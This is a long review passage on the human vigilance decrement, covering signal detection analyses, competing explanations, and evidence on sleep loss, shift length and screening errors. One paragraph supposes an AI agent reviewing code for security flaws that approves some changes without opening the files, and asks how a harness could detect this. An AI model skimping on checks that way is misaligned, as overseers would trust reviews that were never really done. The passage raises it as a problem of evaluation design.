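Each kind of change alters the curve differently. A stricter cutoff shifts the whole curve towards stronger signals. Lower sensitivity (a larger τ) makes the middle of the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top. An attentive person hardly ever misses a very obvious signal, so anyone who misses one was probably not attending. If people lapse on a tenth of the items and never guess "yes", the curve cannot rise above 90 percent, however strong the signal is.

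McCarley and Yamani compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults at the beginning and end of a visual watch in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021). They found that people had become less sensitive to signals, stricter about reporting them and more prone to lapses of attention.

Later researchers have mostly failed to replicate the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted psychometric curves to ANTI-Vea data from 553 people. The criterion and the lapse rate clearly changed, but sensitivity did not. Lapses accounted for the loss of sensitivity that data from this task had earlier seemed to show. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember a standard, and that their memory of it became less precise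 while their perception did not decline. This would fit Parasuraman's finding about successive tasks.

The largest study of a similar task found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, which a blurring memory should have caused. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people watched pairs of small marks and reported when the gap between them was wider than a set size. The researchers added moving visual noise and showed 40 pairs a minute, conditions in which sensitivity ought to fall. Instead, people became stricter about reporting a wide gap, lapsed more and guessed "yes" less often. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified statistical model. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* had already reported the same three changes in two smaller online experiments with the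 same kind of judgement. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, a preregistered replication (one planned in advance), Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) also found that stricter criteria and lapses account for most of the decline.

Another way to detect lapses is to make people answer every time. In most vigilance tasks, a missing response can mean either "no" or "I wasn't looking". Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, had people judge whether each image in a stream was short or long. One image in ten lasted 2.04 seconds, and the rest lasted 1.64. People missed more answers as time went on, but this did not explain why their criterion became stricter. The estimated change in d′ was slightly negative but well within what chance would produce, so a small loss of sensitivity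 is still possible.

There is now good evidence that people usually become stricter about reporting signals during a watch, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are, and that they lapse more often. The stricter criterion seems to account for more of the missed signals than the lapses do. Researchers disagree about whether people also lose sensitivity. The evidence against a general loss is stronger than the evidence for one, but much of it comes from McCarley, Yamani and their collaborators. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* still reports a large fall in d′ over 18 minutes among people who received no feedback, but that experiment relied on hit and false-alarm rates, which cannot separate lost sensitivity from lapses.

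The newer experiments also differ greatly from a night patrol over the Bay of Biscay, because researchers make signals common and watches short to get enough responses to analyse. In the task that Gyles and colleagues used, one item in five was a signal and the watch lasted 12 minutes, compared with roughly one in 150 and two hours in the Mackworth clock test. Sensitivity could hold steady in the shorter task and still decline over two hours with few signals. Harry Jerison foresaw this difficulty in the 1970s. When a colleague proposed changing vigilance tasks so that people would make more false alarms, Jerison replied that the change might remove what made the tasks worth studying.

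### What an accuracy score leaves open

The observer in the worked example can drop from detecting 84 percent of signals to 73 percent in any of three ways. The table shows how each one affects overall accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, when half of the items are signals and when one in 150 is.

| What changes | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy, half signals | Accuracy, 1 in 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
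| Nothing yet | 84% | 2% | 91% | 97.9% |
| d′ falls to 2.68, with the cutoff as far above the non-signals as before | 73% | 2% | 86% | 97.8% |
| *c* rises to 0.90 | 73% | 0.8% | 86% | 99.1% |
| Lapses on 13% of items | 73% | 1.7% | 86% | 98.1% |

Accuracy falls from 91 to 86 percent, whatever the cause, when signals and non-signals are equally common. When signals are rare, accuracy is misleading because it rises if the observer becomes stricter or stops looking, even though the observer misses more submarines. An observer who never reported anything would score 99.3 percent in that case.

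A score can also stay steady because changes cancel out. Gyles and colleagues asked 180 people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds four numbers appeared, and people had to judge from their average whether the activity was malicious. Hits and false alarms barely changed between the first four minutes and the last four. In the fitted model, however, lapses rose from 5 to 7 percent of trials, and the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse fell from 70 to 56 percent. People's estimates of the average also became more precise, which partly offset these changes. Their cutoff for answering "yes" did not move, so even a shift in the cutoff, the best-supported change, does not happen in every task.

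The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that checks a long series of code changes for security flaws. If its accuracy falls from 91 to 86 percent over the run, the agent may be distinguishing flawed code from sound code less well, flagging only the more blatant flaws, or approving some changes without opening the files. The harness's log records which files the agent opened, but not whether their contents affected the verdict. To tell poorer discrimination from a stricter cutoff, an engineer has to count false alarms separately from misses and include enough sound code to detect a drop in the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.8 percent. Any vigilance test for agents would also need some flaws that are almost impossible to overlook, since neither poorer discrimination nor a stricter cutoff could easily explain missing one.

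## Explanations of the human decline

Stricter criteria and more frequent lapses seem to account for most of the human decline, but researchers disagree about what causes them. The most basic disagreement is whether a watch demands too much of people or too little. According to *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003), researchers traditionally regarded watching as tedious but easy work and blamed the decline on a lack of stimulation. The explanation that later became dominant is nearly the opposite, that watching demands too much.

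### Overload

In the overload account, telling signals from non-signals uses limited mental resources. Because items keep coming, watchers use these resources faster than they can replenish them. That leaves less for each new decision, so people miss more signals or take longer to respond. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) defended this view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* with evidence from performance, brain measurements and questionnaires.

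Much of the questionnaire evidence comes from the NASA Task Load Index, which scores how demanding people found a task from 0 to 100. Grier and colleagues had 64 students play quality inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, a picture of a part appeared for a fifth of a second, showing a large green dot with a smaller dot on each side. Normally both small dots were 1 centimetre from the large one. In one part out of 20, one small dot was 1.5 centimetres away, which meant the part was damaged.

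Half of the students rated the workload of this simple task near the upper end of the scale, far above another group's rating for sorting playing cards. The other half answered questions about stress. They finished the watch more distressed and less engaged than a general population sample, and more worried about their performance than when they had started.

These ratings are good evidence that watching is unpleasant and takes effort, but not that any mental capacity runs out. The card sorters worked for only four minutes, so the watchers' higher ratings may partly reflect their longer task. The watchers also rated their workload only once, at the end, so their ratings cannot show whether their capacity fell along the way. People who were bored would also report low engagement.

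A more direct test is to give watchers something to remember. If memory and watching draw on the same limited supply, performance should fall faster when people have to do both. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments that support this. In one, accuracy fell more over time when people had to remember spatial information than when they had to remember other kinds. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite another study in which memory load made no difference. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes a study using pairs of digits in which people declined faster when they did not have to remember anything.

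Slow responses may explain some of the apparent effect of memory. Comparing an item with a remembered standard takes longer than comparing two items on a screen, and many experimenters count a late answer as a miss. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 57 people who watched pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes. One group looked for pairs that did not match, while the other looked for a red "p" with a blue "d", a combination they had to remember. The researchers used a pretest to set each person's display time so that everyone started at about the same level. Accuracy fell at the same rate in both groups. The memory group was less accurate overall only when the researchers counted responses slower than 1.5 seconds as misses, and even then its accuracy did not fall faster.

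In Curley and colleagues' own experiment, 30 people compared the lengths of two lines, either with each other or with a length they had to remember. The researchers expected the memory task to produce more false alarms, but it produced fewer. They suggest that keeping a standard in mind prepared people for the next item. This result is not what one would expect from the overload account, but it is only modest evidence against it because overall accuracy was about the same in both tasks.

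The evidence on sensitivity is also a problem for the overload account. Gartenberg and colleagues note that in most versions of the account, a shortage of resources makes people worse at telling signals from non-signals. Recent experiments have mostly found stricter criteria and more lapses instead. People may lapse because they have run low on resources, but this explanation makes the account much harder to distinguish from its rivals.

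### What could be running out

The overload account is circular if the only evidence that a resource has run down is the decline that this is meant to explain. The review *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes resources as a general-purpose metaphor with limited power to explain. Gartenberg and colleagues find a similar problem in the claim that memory has its own resource, because much of the evidence comes from the same contrast between tasks that the claim is meant to explain.

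Helton and Russell (2015) make the overload account more specific. They write that particular executive resources decline, the ones people use to direct their own thinking, rather than willpower in general. The weakened evidence for "ego depletion", the idea that all self-control draws on a single reserve, therefore doesn't count against the overload account. But greater specificity won't make the account easier to test if theorists can propose a new resource for each new result.

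To avoid circularity, researchers need to measure the resource separately from performance. Warm and colleagues tried to do this partly by using ultrasound to measure how fast blood flows to the brain. Guidetti and colleagues report that the flow slows during a watch as performance declines. Blood carries glucose, the brain's main fuel, so some researchers inferred that the fuel was running short. But the measurements leave open which change came first. A less active part of the brain needs less blood, so the flow would also slow if people stopped trying.

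There are other reasons to doubt that low blood glucose explains the decline. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) point out that the brain's total energy use hardly changes with what a person is thinking about. They add that a general energy shortage would not explain why controlled thinking is tiring when seeing is not. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite reports that low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention.

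Guidetti and colleagues argue instead that the decline comes from depletion of glycogen, a form of glucose stored in astrocytes, which are cells that support neurons. Neurons could draw on this reserve when they need more energy than the blood can deliver. A fast stream of items would drain the reserve sooner, which would explain why a high event rate makes the decline steeper. The idea is testable, but Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that researchers have yet to establish whether glucose or glycogen plays any causal part.

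Wiehler and colleagues proposed that hard thinking releases glutamate, which builds up in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlled thinking. Glutamate is the main chemical that neurons use to excite one another, but too much of it outside the cells can disrupt signalling and even damage the cells. The researchers suggested that the brain limits the build-up by making further use of that region harder.

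In one study, participants worked on letter tasks for 6.25 hours. Twenty-four people did a hard version, in which they compared each letter with the one three places back or switched between two rules 12 times in every 24 letters. The other 16 compared each letter with the one just before it or switched rules only once. Between blocks, everyone chose between a smaller reward and a larger one that required more waiting, effort or risk. Over the day, the hard-task group increasingly chose options that required less waiting or effort, and the easy-task group did not.

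The researchers also used a scanner to measure brain chemistry at the start, middle and end of the day. By the end, the hard-task group had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex than the easy-task group, but there was no such difference in the visual cortex. The prefrontal difference was statistically significant in two of the three ways of calculating it. However, it arose because glutamate fell in the easy-task group, not because glutamate rose in the hard-task group. Wiehler and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the unfamiliar scanner had raised everyone's glutamate in the morning.

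A second measurement fitted the theory better. Glutamate and the related chemical glutamine diffused more freely in the prefrontal cortex of the hard-task group as the day went on, perhaps because more of them had moved outside the cells. People with a larger increase in diffusion shifted more towards low-cost choices, with a correlation of 0.43. The amount of glutamate did not correlate significantly with the choices.

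The study by Wiehler and colleagues is interesting evidence about a long day's work, but it has limited relevance to the vigilance decrement because its tasks had no rare signals to watch for. Accuracy fell slightly over the day, but no faster in the hard-task group than in the easy-task group, and both groups reported becoming tired at about the same rate. The scans were also more than two hours apart, which is too far apart to track a decline that tends to be half complete within the first 15 minutes of a watch. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and cannot show that glutamate caused the change in people's choices.

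### Underload

According to the underload account, the decline begins with monotony. A watcher sees the same thing repeatedly, and responding to it becomes routine. The part of the mind that supervises routine behaviour then becomes less effective, attention drifts from the task, and the watcher can miss a signal and continue the routine. Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues developed this idea in the late 1990s and called the resulting state mindlessness.

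The Sustained Attention to Response Task, or SART, was designed to make people's attention drift. People see a stream of single digits and press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. This reverses the usual vigilance task, in which people respond only to the rare signal. Constant pressing should quickly become automatic, so that anyone whose attention has drifted will press for the 3 as well. *The vigilance decrement* reports that in the original 1997 study, people with brain injuries made more of these errors than healthy people did, and those with more severe injuries made more. Among healthy people, those who made more errors also had more everyday slips of attention, by their own account or a relative's.

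These results suggest that the SART measures an aspect of absent-mindedness, but they don't suggest that absent-mindedness causes the decline on traditional vigilance tasks. Grier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who described themselves as absent-minded did as well as others on such a task, though they found it more demanding. They may have kept up by trying harder, which would be inconsistent with doing the task mindlessly.

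Grier and colleagues tested the mindlessness explanation with students acting as factory inspectors. Half of them did the reversed task, pressing a key for each good part and doing nothing when they saw a damaged one. A student who made no mistakes would press about 950 times. If constant pressing makes people mindless, these students should have found the work less demanding, and their performance should have declined more. Instead, they rated the workload and stress about the same as the others did, and their decline was smaller. They also wrongly rejected 15.8 percent of the good parts, compared with 3.0 percent in the ordinary version. Grier and colleagues suggest that having to hold back now and then made it harder to press at other times.

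Scoring may partly explain the smaller decline. An inattentive inspector who did nothing would miss a damaged part in the ordinary version but get credit for detecting it in the reversed one. However, if people failed to respond more often as time went on, they should also have wrongly rejected more good parts, and these errors did not increase significantly. The workload ratings are weaker evidence against the underload account than Grier and colleagues suggest. As Guidetti and colleagues point out, supporters of the mindlessness account can say that coming back from a mindless state takes effort, and someone who had to do this repeatedly for 50 minutes might well call the work demanding.

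*The vigilance decrement* cites a 2024 study by Bedi and colleagues, who linked SART errors to a general readiness to press the key. Someone who presses for a 3 may therefore have been paying attention but moving too fast to stop. Bedi and colleagues also argued that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the SART to be a good vigilance task.

In the mind-wandering account, another version of the underload account, attention moves to the person's own thoughts, such as plans for the evening, rather than fading. This account has better support than the mindlessness account. People report more thoughts unrelated to the task as time goes on, whereas Guidetti and colleagues argue that the overload account predicts fewer, because daydreaming would need some of the same dwindling resources. But an exhausted watcher might also give up and daydream, so mind-wandering could be a result of the decline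 as well as its cause. Asking people what they are thinking about also briefly interrupts the monotony that is supposed to make their minds wander.

### Adding work to a watch

Giving people more to do should worsen the decline if overload causes it, but reduce it if monotony does, at least when the extra work is interesting. Researchers have found both effects. In several experiments that Hemmerich and colleagues review, performance declined more as tasks became more demanding. In others, people did worse on a simple task than when they had two tasks at once, and more varied targets improved performance even though they were harder to recognise. Extra work also helped Adams's watchers, who slowed down only when they had no decision to make about the signals.

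These results could be reconciled if people do best with a moderate amount of work. Some researchers call the fatigue of having too little to do "passive fatigue" and the fatigue of having too much to do "active fatigue". Luna and colleagues tested the idea with the ANTI-Vea, a task in which people watch for arrows that are slightly out of place. Everyone saw the same displays, but the instructions differed. One group reported only the misplaced arrows, a second also stopped a countdown that appeared from time to time, and a third did both and reported which way the other arrows pointed. Detection of the misplaced arrows fell over time in the groups with one task and three tasks but held steady in the group with two.

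Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024) did not replicate the result in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, which repeated the one-task and two-task conditions with 120 new people. They had registered their predictions in advance. Half of the participants received a weak electrical current through the scalp, and the rest received a sham treatment. In the sham group, detection fell by about the same amount with two tasks as with one. It fell more steeply in data from earlier experiments with three tasks.

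This result is weaker evidence for overload than it appears, because the three-task condition added a conflict as well as more work. People in that condition reported the direction of most arrows but had to stop themselves from doing so when an arrow was out of place, which the other groups did not have to do. The three-task group also did worse from the start, detecting 82 percent of the misplaced arrows in the first block, compared with 94 percent for one task and 96 percent for two. And the researchers did not randomly assign people between the new conditions and the old one.

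The idea that moderate work is best is also hard to test, because almost any result fits it unless researchers specify beforehand how much work is moderate for a given person. Otherwise, they can explain a benefit from extra work by saying the original task had too little, and a harm by saying it already had enough. Extra work can also both relieve monotony and take attention away from the signals. The balance between these effects probably varies with the task, so these experiments cannot show that either account is right in general.

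### Attention that goes elsewhere

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed in 2015 that people lose control over where their attention goes, rather than running out of it. In their resource-control theory, each person has a fixed amount of attention, and the mind wanders by default. Keeping attention on a task takes executive control, the ability to hold on to a goal and resist distractions. This control weakens with time on watch, so a growing share of attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Performance suffers once the task gets less attention than it requires.

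Suppose a person has 100 units of attention and starts with 90 of them on the task, but each minute one more unit drifts to other thoughts. Performance will start to fall after 40 minutes on a task that needs 50 units, and after 10 minutes on one that needs 80. Harder tasks can therefore show an earlier decline even though the person still has all 100 units. More interesting work can help if it slows the drift. On an easy task, people can daydream for some time without doing worse, which may be why mind-wandering does not always go with worse performance.

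Eye movements in Gartenberg and colleagues' letter experiment are consistent with weakening control. As the watch went on, people took longer to look at the first letter, move on to the second and respond, and they more often failed to look at both. The researchers attribute this to "microlapses", interruptions in goal-directed thinking that last tens of milliseconds and become more frequent over time. A few microlapses only slow a person down, but several in a row can last as long as the letters are on the screen.

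Resource-control theory does not clearly explain why control weakens. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the weakening as a shift to less effortful ways of doing the task, as people adjust to how unlikely a signal is. Gartenberg and colleagues describe it as a depletion of the resources for executive control. On the second reading, the theory still relies on depletion, and nobody has said what is being depleted.

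Early tests went against the theory. In one, executive control did not change over time, but the researchers did not measure vigilance, and they used a task on which people usually improve with practice. In another, people who had already tired out their executive control did no worse on a later vigilance task than people who had not. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, argued that neither experiment had checked whether executive control and vigilance decline together.

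One study tested whether executive control weakens over time, using existing ANTI-Vea data from 617 people, 589 of whom were included in the analysis. It measured executive control with the trials in which people reported the direction of a central arrow surrounded by other arrows. People are slower and make more errors when the surrounding arrows point the other way, and a larger effect means they are worse at ignoring the distraction. Over 33 minutes, the effect grew, which indicates that control weakened, and people detected fewer misplaced arrows. People whose control weakened more also tended to have a larger drop in detection.

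But the correlation was only −0.14, so differences in one decline accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in the other. People whose control did not weaken still detected fewer signals as time went on. They also became slower to stop the countdown, if anything slightly more so than people whose control had weakened. Luna and colleagues concluded that there must be other causes.

The true link could be stronger than this, because the researchers' measure of how much each person's control changed was unreliable. Random error in a measure weakens its correlations, and it may also have put some people whose control was weakening into the wrong group. Luna and colleagues found a similar link with detection in a second dataset, so the link is probably real. But if weakening control were the main cause of the decline, a sample this large should have shown a clearer link.

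### Whether the watch is worth the effort

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a different reason why attention leaves a task. In their 2013 opportunity-cost model, attention is again limited but not used up. Attending to one thing means not attending to something else, and people continually weigh the benefit of carrying on against what they are missing, mostly without being aware of it. A watch offers few rewards, so after a while almost anything else, including daydreaming, seems a better use of attention. People then put less effort into the task, though they could still do it if the rewards were high enough.

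The best evidence for a motivational explanation is that incentives can reduce the decline. Luna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had worked for 60 minutes improved when they were unexpectedly offered money. In another, people declined less when an error could cost them a large sum. Neither result would be likely if the decline were only a loss of ability. But the recovery in the first experiment was partial, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards during a watch have helped only briefly. It is not obvious why the improvement would fade if people could still perform well and had a good reason to.

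Evidence from high-stakes work is also divided. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people's ability to detect signs of cancer in mammograms did not fall over time. The stakes may have kept them attentive, but wartime radar observers had at least as much reason to concentrate and still missed submarines.

Wiehler and colleagues object that the opportunity-cost model leaves fatigue without a real function, because a person could switch to a better option without feeling tired first. They add that people with depression or burnout are often too fatigued to enjoy the opportunities that fatigue is supposed to make them pursue. In their own proposal, people still weigh costs and benefits, but there is a physical reason for the cost to rise. This would explain why their participants kept performing well on tasks that paid for correct answers while avoiding effort in their other choices.

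The opportunity-cost model can also be as circular as the overload account, because a researcher can always explain a drop in performance by saying that the alternatives had become more attractive. A fairer test would change the alternatives but keep the vigilance task the same, for instance by letting some people have a phone within reach. Grier and colleagues and Gartenberg and colleagues took people's phones away, which is a sensible way to prevent distraction but also removes one of the main things the model is about.

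### Learning that signals are rare

In the expectancy account, people learn during the watch how often to expect a signal. James Deese suggested in 1955 that an observer continually averages what has happened so far and uses the result to predict what will come next. People often start a watch expecting too many signals. When few appear, they lower their estimate and become stricter about what they report as a signal, so they miss more real ones.

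Signal detection theory can show how large this effect might be. Let *p* be the share of items that an observer believes to be signals. If misses and false alarms matter equally, the observer will be right most often with a response criterion of

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / d′.

The observer in the earlier example has a d′ of 3.05 and at first detects 84 percent of signals. This is what we would expect if the observer believed that about one item in six was a signal, which gives a *c* of 0.53. If the observer later believes that only one in 17 is a signal, *c* rises to 0.91 and hits fall to 73 percent. A change of belief is therefore enough to produce a typical vigilance decrement, without any loss of sensitivity or any lapses.

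People may not follow this formula, however. Craig, who developed Deese's idea in the 1970s, proposed that they match the number of signals they report to the number they think there are. Suppose one item in 40 is really a signal. Our observer would begin by making about 1.6 reports for every signal, of which 0.84 are hits and 0.78 are false alarms. After the change in criterion, the observer would make about 1.0 reports for every signal and, by Craig's account, would have no reason to become stricter. An observer who used the formula and knew the true rate would adopt an even stricter criterion, a *c* of 1.2, and detect only 63 percent of the signals.

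Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978. *The vigilance decrement* describes the results as strong support for the idea that people at first report too many signals and then cut back towards the true number. A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun also fits this idea. People looked at rows of six disks and reported any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of such rows varied from 2 to 36 percent. People reported more rows when signals were more common. Over time they became stricter, especially when signals were rare, while d′ did not change.

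The account can also explain why feedback tends to reduce the decline. Without it, people cannot count the signals they miss, so they may underestimate how often signals occur. That would make them even more reluctant to report a signal, and they would miss more of them.

Learning cannot be the whole explanation. It does not explain why people have lapses in which they miss obvious signals. It also does not easily explain why a half-hour's rest restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, since people do not learn how common signals are by resting, although they might return to their earlier expectations after a break. After several days on the same task, Adams's participants must have learned how often signals came, but they still slowed down within each session. The wartime radar observers, too, presumably knew before they took off that submarines were rare.

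Even so, this is probably the best explanation of the stricter criterion, which is the best-supported change. It requires only that observers learn from recent input, so even a rested observer would become stricter after a long period without signals. A language model with a long series of non-signals in its context could also become stricter.

### What each account says has changed

These explanations are largely compatible. Someone could learn that signals are rare, grow bored as a result and start to daydream, all in the same half-hour. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that no single theory would cover everything known about vigilance, and *The vigilance decrement* reaches the same conclusion. Expectancy best explains why people become stricter about reporting signals, while drifting attention more naturally explains lapses. There is strong evidence that watching is hard work, but much weaker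 evidence that people decline because they use up some resource.

| Account | What changes inside the person | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Mental resources run down faster than they recover | The wish to do well |
| Mindlessness | Responding becomes routine and attention withdraws from the task | The resources available |
| Mind-wandering | Attention moves from the task to the person's own thoughts | The total amount of attention |
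| Resource control | Control over attention weakens, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts | The total amount of attention |
| Opportunity cost | Carrying on comes to seem less worthwhile than the alternatives | The ability to do the task |
| Expectancy | The person expects fewer signals and wants more evidence before reporting one | Sensitivity, attention and energy |

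## Fatigue and error at work

A nurse who makes a mistake at six in the morning, near the end of a night shift, may blame fatigue. Fatigue could mean that the nurse has been doing the same work for ten hours, has not slept since the previous day, or is working when the body is least ready to be awake. Experiments on watchkeeping mostly concern the first of these, time on task. Loss of sleep and time of day have separate effects, but all three usually occur together at work, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of another.

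### The psychomotor vigilance task

Sleep researchers mostly measure alertness with the psychomotor vigilance task, or PVT. *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss* (Basner and Dinges, 2011) describes a version in which a person watches a red box on a screen for 10 minutes. At random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, a millisecond counter appears in the box, and the person presses a button to stop it. A response that takes 500 milliseconds or more counts as a lapse. A press before the counter appears, or less than 100 milliseconds after, is a false start.

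Despite its name, the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) is not much like the Mackworth clock. Its signals are obvious and come about nine times a minute, so people don't have to distinguish them from other events or wait long for one. PVT lapses are also a broader category than the lapses estimated from psychometric curves, because they include late responses, such as one after 600 milliseconds, where the person did notice the signal.

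Basner and Dinges analysed tests of 31 people who stayed awake for 33 hours. From the 15th hour onwards, they had about 11 more lapses per test than before. Another 43 people, who spent only four hours a night in bed for five nights, had about one extra lapse per test after the first night and eight after the fifth.

The harm keeps growing if the short nights continue. *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) describes an experiment in which people spent four, six or eight hours a night in bed for 14 days. Lapses increased steadily in the four-hour and six-hour groups. By the end, the four-hour group had nearly as many lapses as people did in the daytime during 88 hours without sleep. But participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose only a little after the first few days, so people are probably poor judges of whether they have adapted to short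 nights.

Sleep loss also makes performance decline more with time on task. Basner and Dinges found that the gap between tired and rested people widened during the 10-minute test. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* reports that in a longer session on a Friday, people with a sleep debt lapsed more than a control group in the last 10-minute block but not in the first. A quick check at the start of a shift could therefore pass someone who will do badly later.

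### Separating time awake from time of day

Van Dongen and Dinges describe two processes that control alertness. Pressure for sleep builds while people are awake and falls while they sleep. The body clock produces an opposing pressure to stay awake, which is strongest in the early evening and weakest in the early morning. During the day the two roughly offset each other, so people can stay alert for many hours. At night the pressure to stay awake weakens when the pressure for sleep is high.

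Keeping people up all night cannot separate the effects of time awake from those of the body clock, because every extra hour awake is also a later hour on the clock. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* acknowledges this limitation in its own experiment. A method called forced desynchrony solves the problem. In *Uncovering Residual Effects of Chronic Sleep Loss on Human Performance*, Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2010) had nine people live for three weeks on "days" of 42.85 hours, with 32.85 hours awake and 10 in bed. The body clock cannot follow such a schedule and keeps to a cycle of about 24.2 hours. People therefore reached their 20th hour awake at different points in that cycle, and the researchers could compare their performance across those points.

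In one study, people followed a schedule that allowed the equivalent of only 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours. Two hours after waking, they responded almost as fast in the third week (a median of 291 milliseconds) as in the first (256). After 30 hours awake, their median response time was 667 milliseconds in the first week and about 2,000 in the second and third. One long sleep restored their performance for the first few hours of the day, but after weeks of short sleep it then declined much faster. They performed worst when their body clock was at about 3 to 7 a.m.

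The figure of 2,000 milliseconds is less reliable than the overall pattern, which also appeared in other measures of response time. Cohen and colleagues tested only nine people, and Basner and Dinges found that two very vulnerable people out of 31 could dominate an average of median response times.

The effect of time awake depends on the time of day, so there is no single number of waking hours after which work becomes unsafe. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* describes a forced-desynchrony experiment in which 25 hours awake had only a small effect on a symbol-matching test at 10 p.m. At 6 a.m., people did fairly well after 5 to 10 hours awake and very badly after 20 to 25.

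### Monotony and sustained demand

Time on task can cause passive fatigue, which comes from monotony, or active fatigue, which comes from sustained demand. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, link passive fatigue to the underload account of the vigilance decrement and active fatigue to the overload account. Someone supervising a car that steers itself risks passive fatigue, while driving for hours in heavy traffic is more likely to cause active fatigue.

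In one simulator study, people monitored a car that controlled its own speed and steering. Their pupils shrank as the drive went on, a sign of falling arousal, and they reported more mind-wandering at the end. In another study, people who drove manually and earned game-like rewards for driving well took longer to feel tired and drifted out of their lane less. Rewards may make a dull drive more engaging, but a driver who is already overloaded might benefit more from a lighter workload.

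Chong and Baldwin suggest that active fatigue develops because mental work strengthens connections between neurons, which sleep later rebalances. If so, active fatigue and sleep loss would partly share a cause. But Mackworth found that half an hour's rest, without sleep, fully restored performance on his clock test, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

### Shorter shifts for hospital doctors

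The best-known trial of working hours took place in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. In *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned interns, doctors in their first year of training, to a traditional schedule in one unit and a shorter one in the other. The traditional schedule included shifts of up to 34 hours and averaged 77 to 81 hours a week. The shorter one limited shifts to about 16 hours and weeks to 60 to 63 hours. Physicians observed the interns day and night, and two other physicians, who did not know the intern's schedule, judged each suspected error.

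Interns made 36 percent more serious errors on the traditional schedule than on the shorter one (136.0 versus 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days). They also slept nearly an hour more per day on the shorter schedule. But the shorter schedule used four interns instead of three, so a lighter workload may explain some of the improvement. The observers also knew which schedule they were watching, though the judges did not.

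A larger trial found the opposite. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) compared similar schedules at six children's intensive care units over 38,821 patient-days. Doctors made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days without the long shifts and 79.0 with them. After adjustment for site and period, the risk was 53 percent higher without the long shifts, although the doctors slept more. Their performance on cognitive tests also improved, according to the investigators, whom Peck quotes in *Physician's Weekly*.

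This time the units had not hired enough extra doctors, and the average number of patients per doctor rose from 6.7 to 8.8. Errors increased at the three units that started with the most patients per doctor and fell at the one that started with the fewest. Workload is a plausible explanation but an uncertain one, because the relative risk on the schedule without long shifts was 0.54, 0.74 or 1.32, depending on how the researchers entered workload into their model.

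Landrigan and colleagues also cite two other large trials, FIRST and iCOMPARE, in which limits on shifts did not change death rates. However, death rates are an insensitive measure of error. In the Boston trial, about 85 percent of the interns' serious errors on the traditional schedule either never reached the patient or caused no detectable harm.

Accident records from other industries suggest that risk rises late in a shift. Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, combined several sets of these records and estimated that risk in the twelfth hour was more than double the average for the first eight, and that it was about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. These estimates depend on knowing how many people were still at work in each hour, since fewer people work a twelfth hour than a second. People in their twelfth hour have also been awake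 longer and are working at a different time of day, so the twelfth-hour estimate doesn't isolate the effect of time on task.

### Reading mammograms

In England's breast screening programme, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of a few dozen women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, tested whether the specialists would catch more cancers if they read each batch in different orders. For some batches, both specialists worked in the same order. For the others, one worked backwards, so the women one specialist saw last were the first the other saw. Among almost 1.2 million women in the trial, the specialists found cancer in 0.88 percent when they used different orders and 0.87 percent when they used the same order.

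This comparison alone could easily have missed a decline. Suppose each specialist misses 10 percent of cancers at the start of a batch, rising steadily to 20 percent at the end, and a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it independently. Together they would miss 2.3 percent of cancers when working in the same order and 2.2 percent when working in different orders. With about 5,300 cancers in each half of the trial, the difference would be about nine cancers, well within chance variation.

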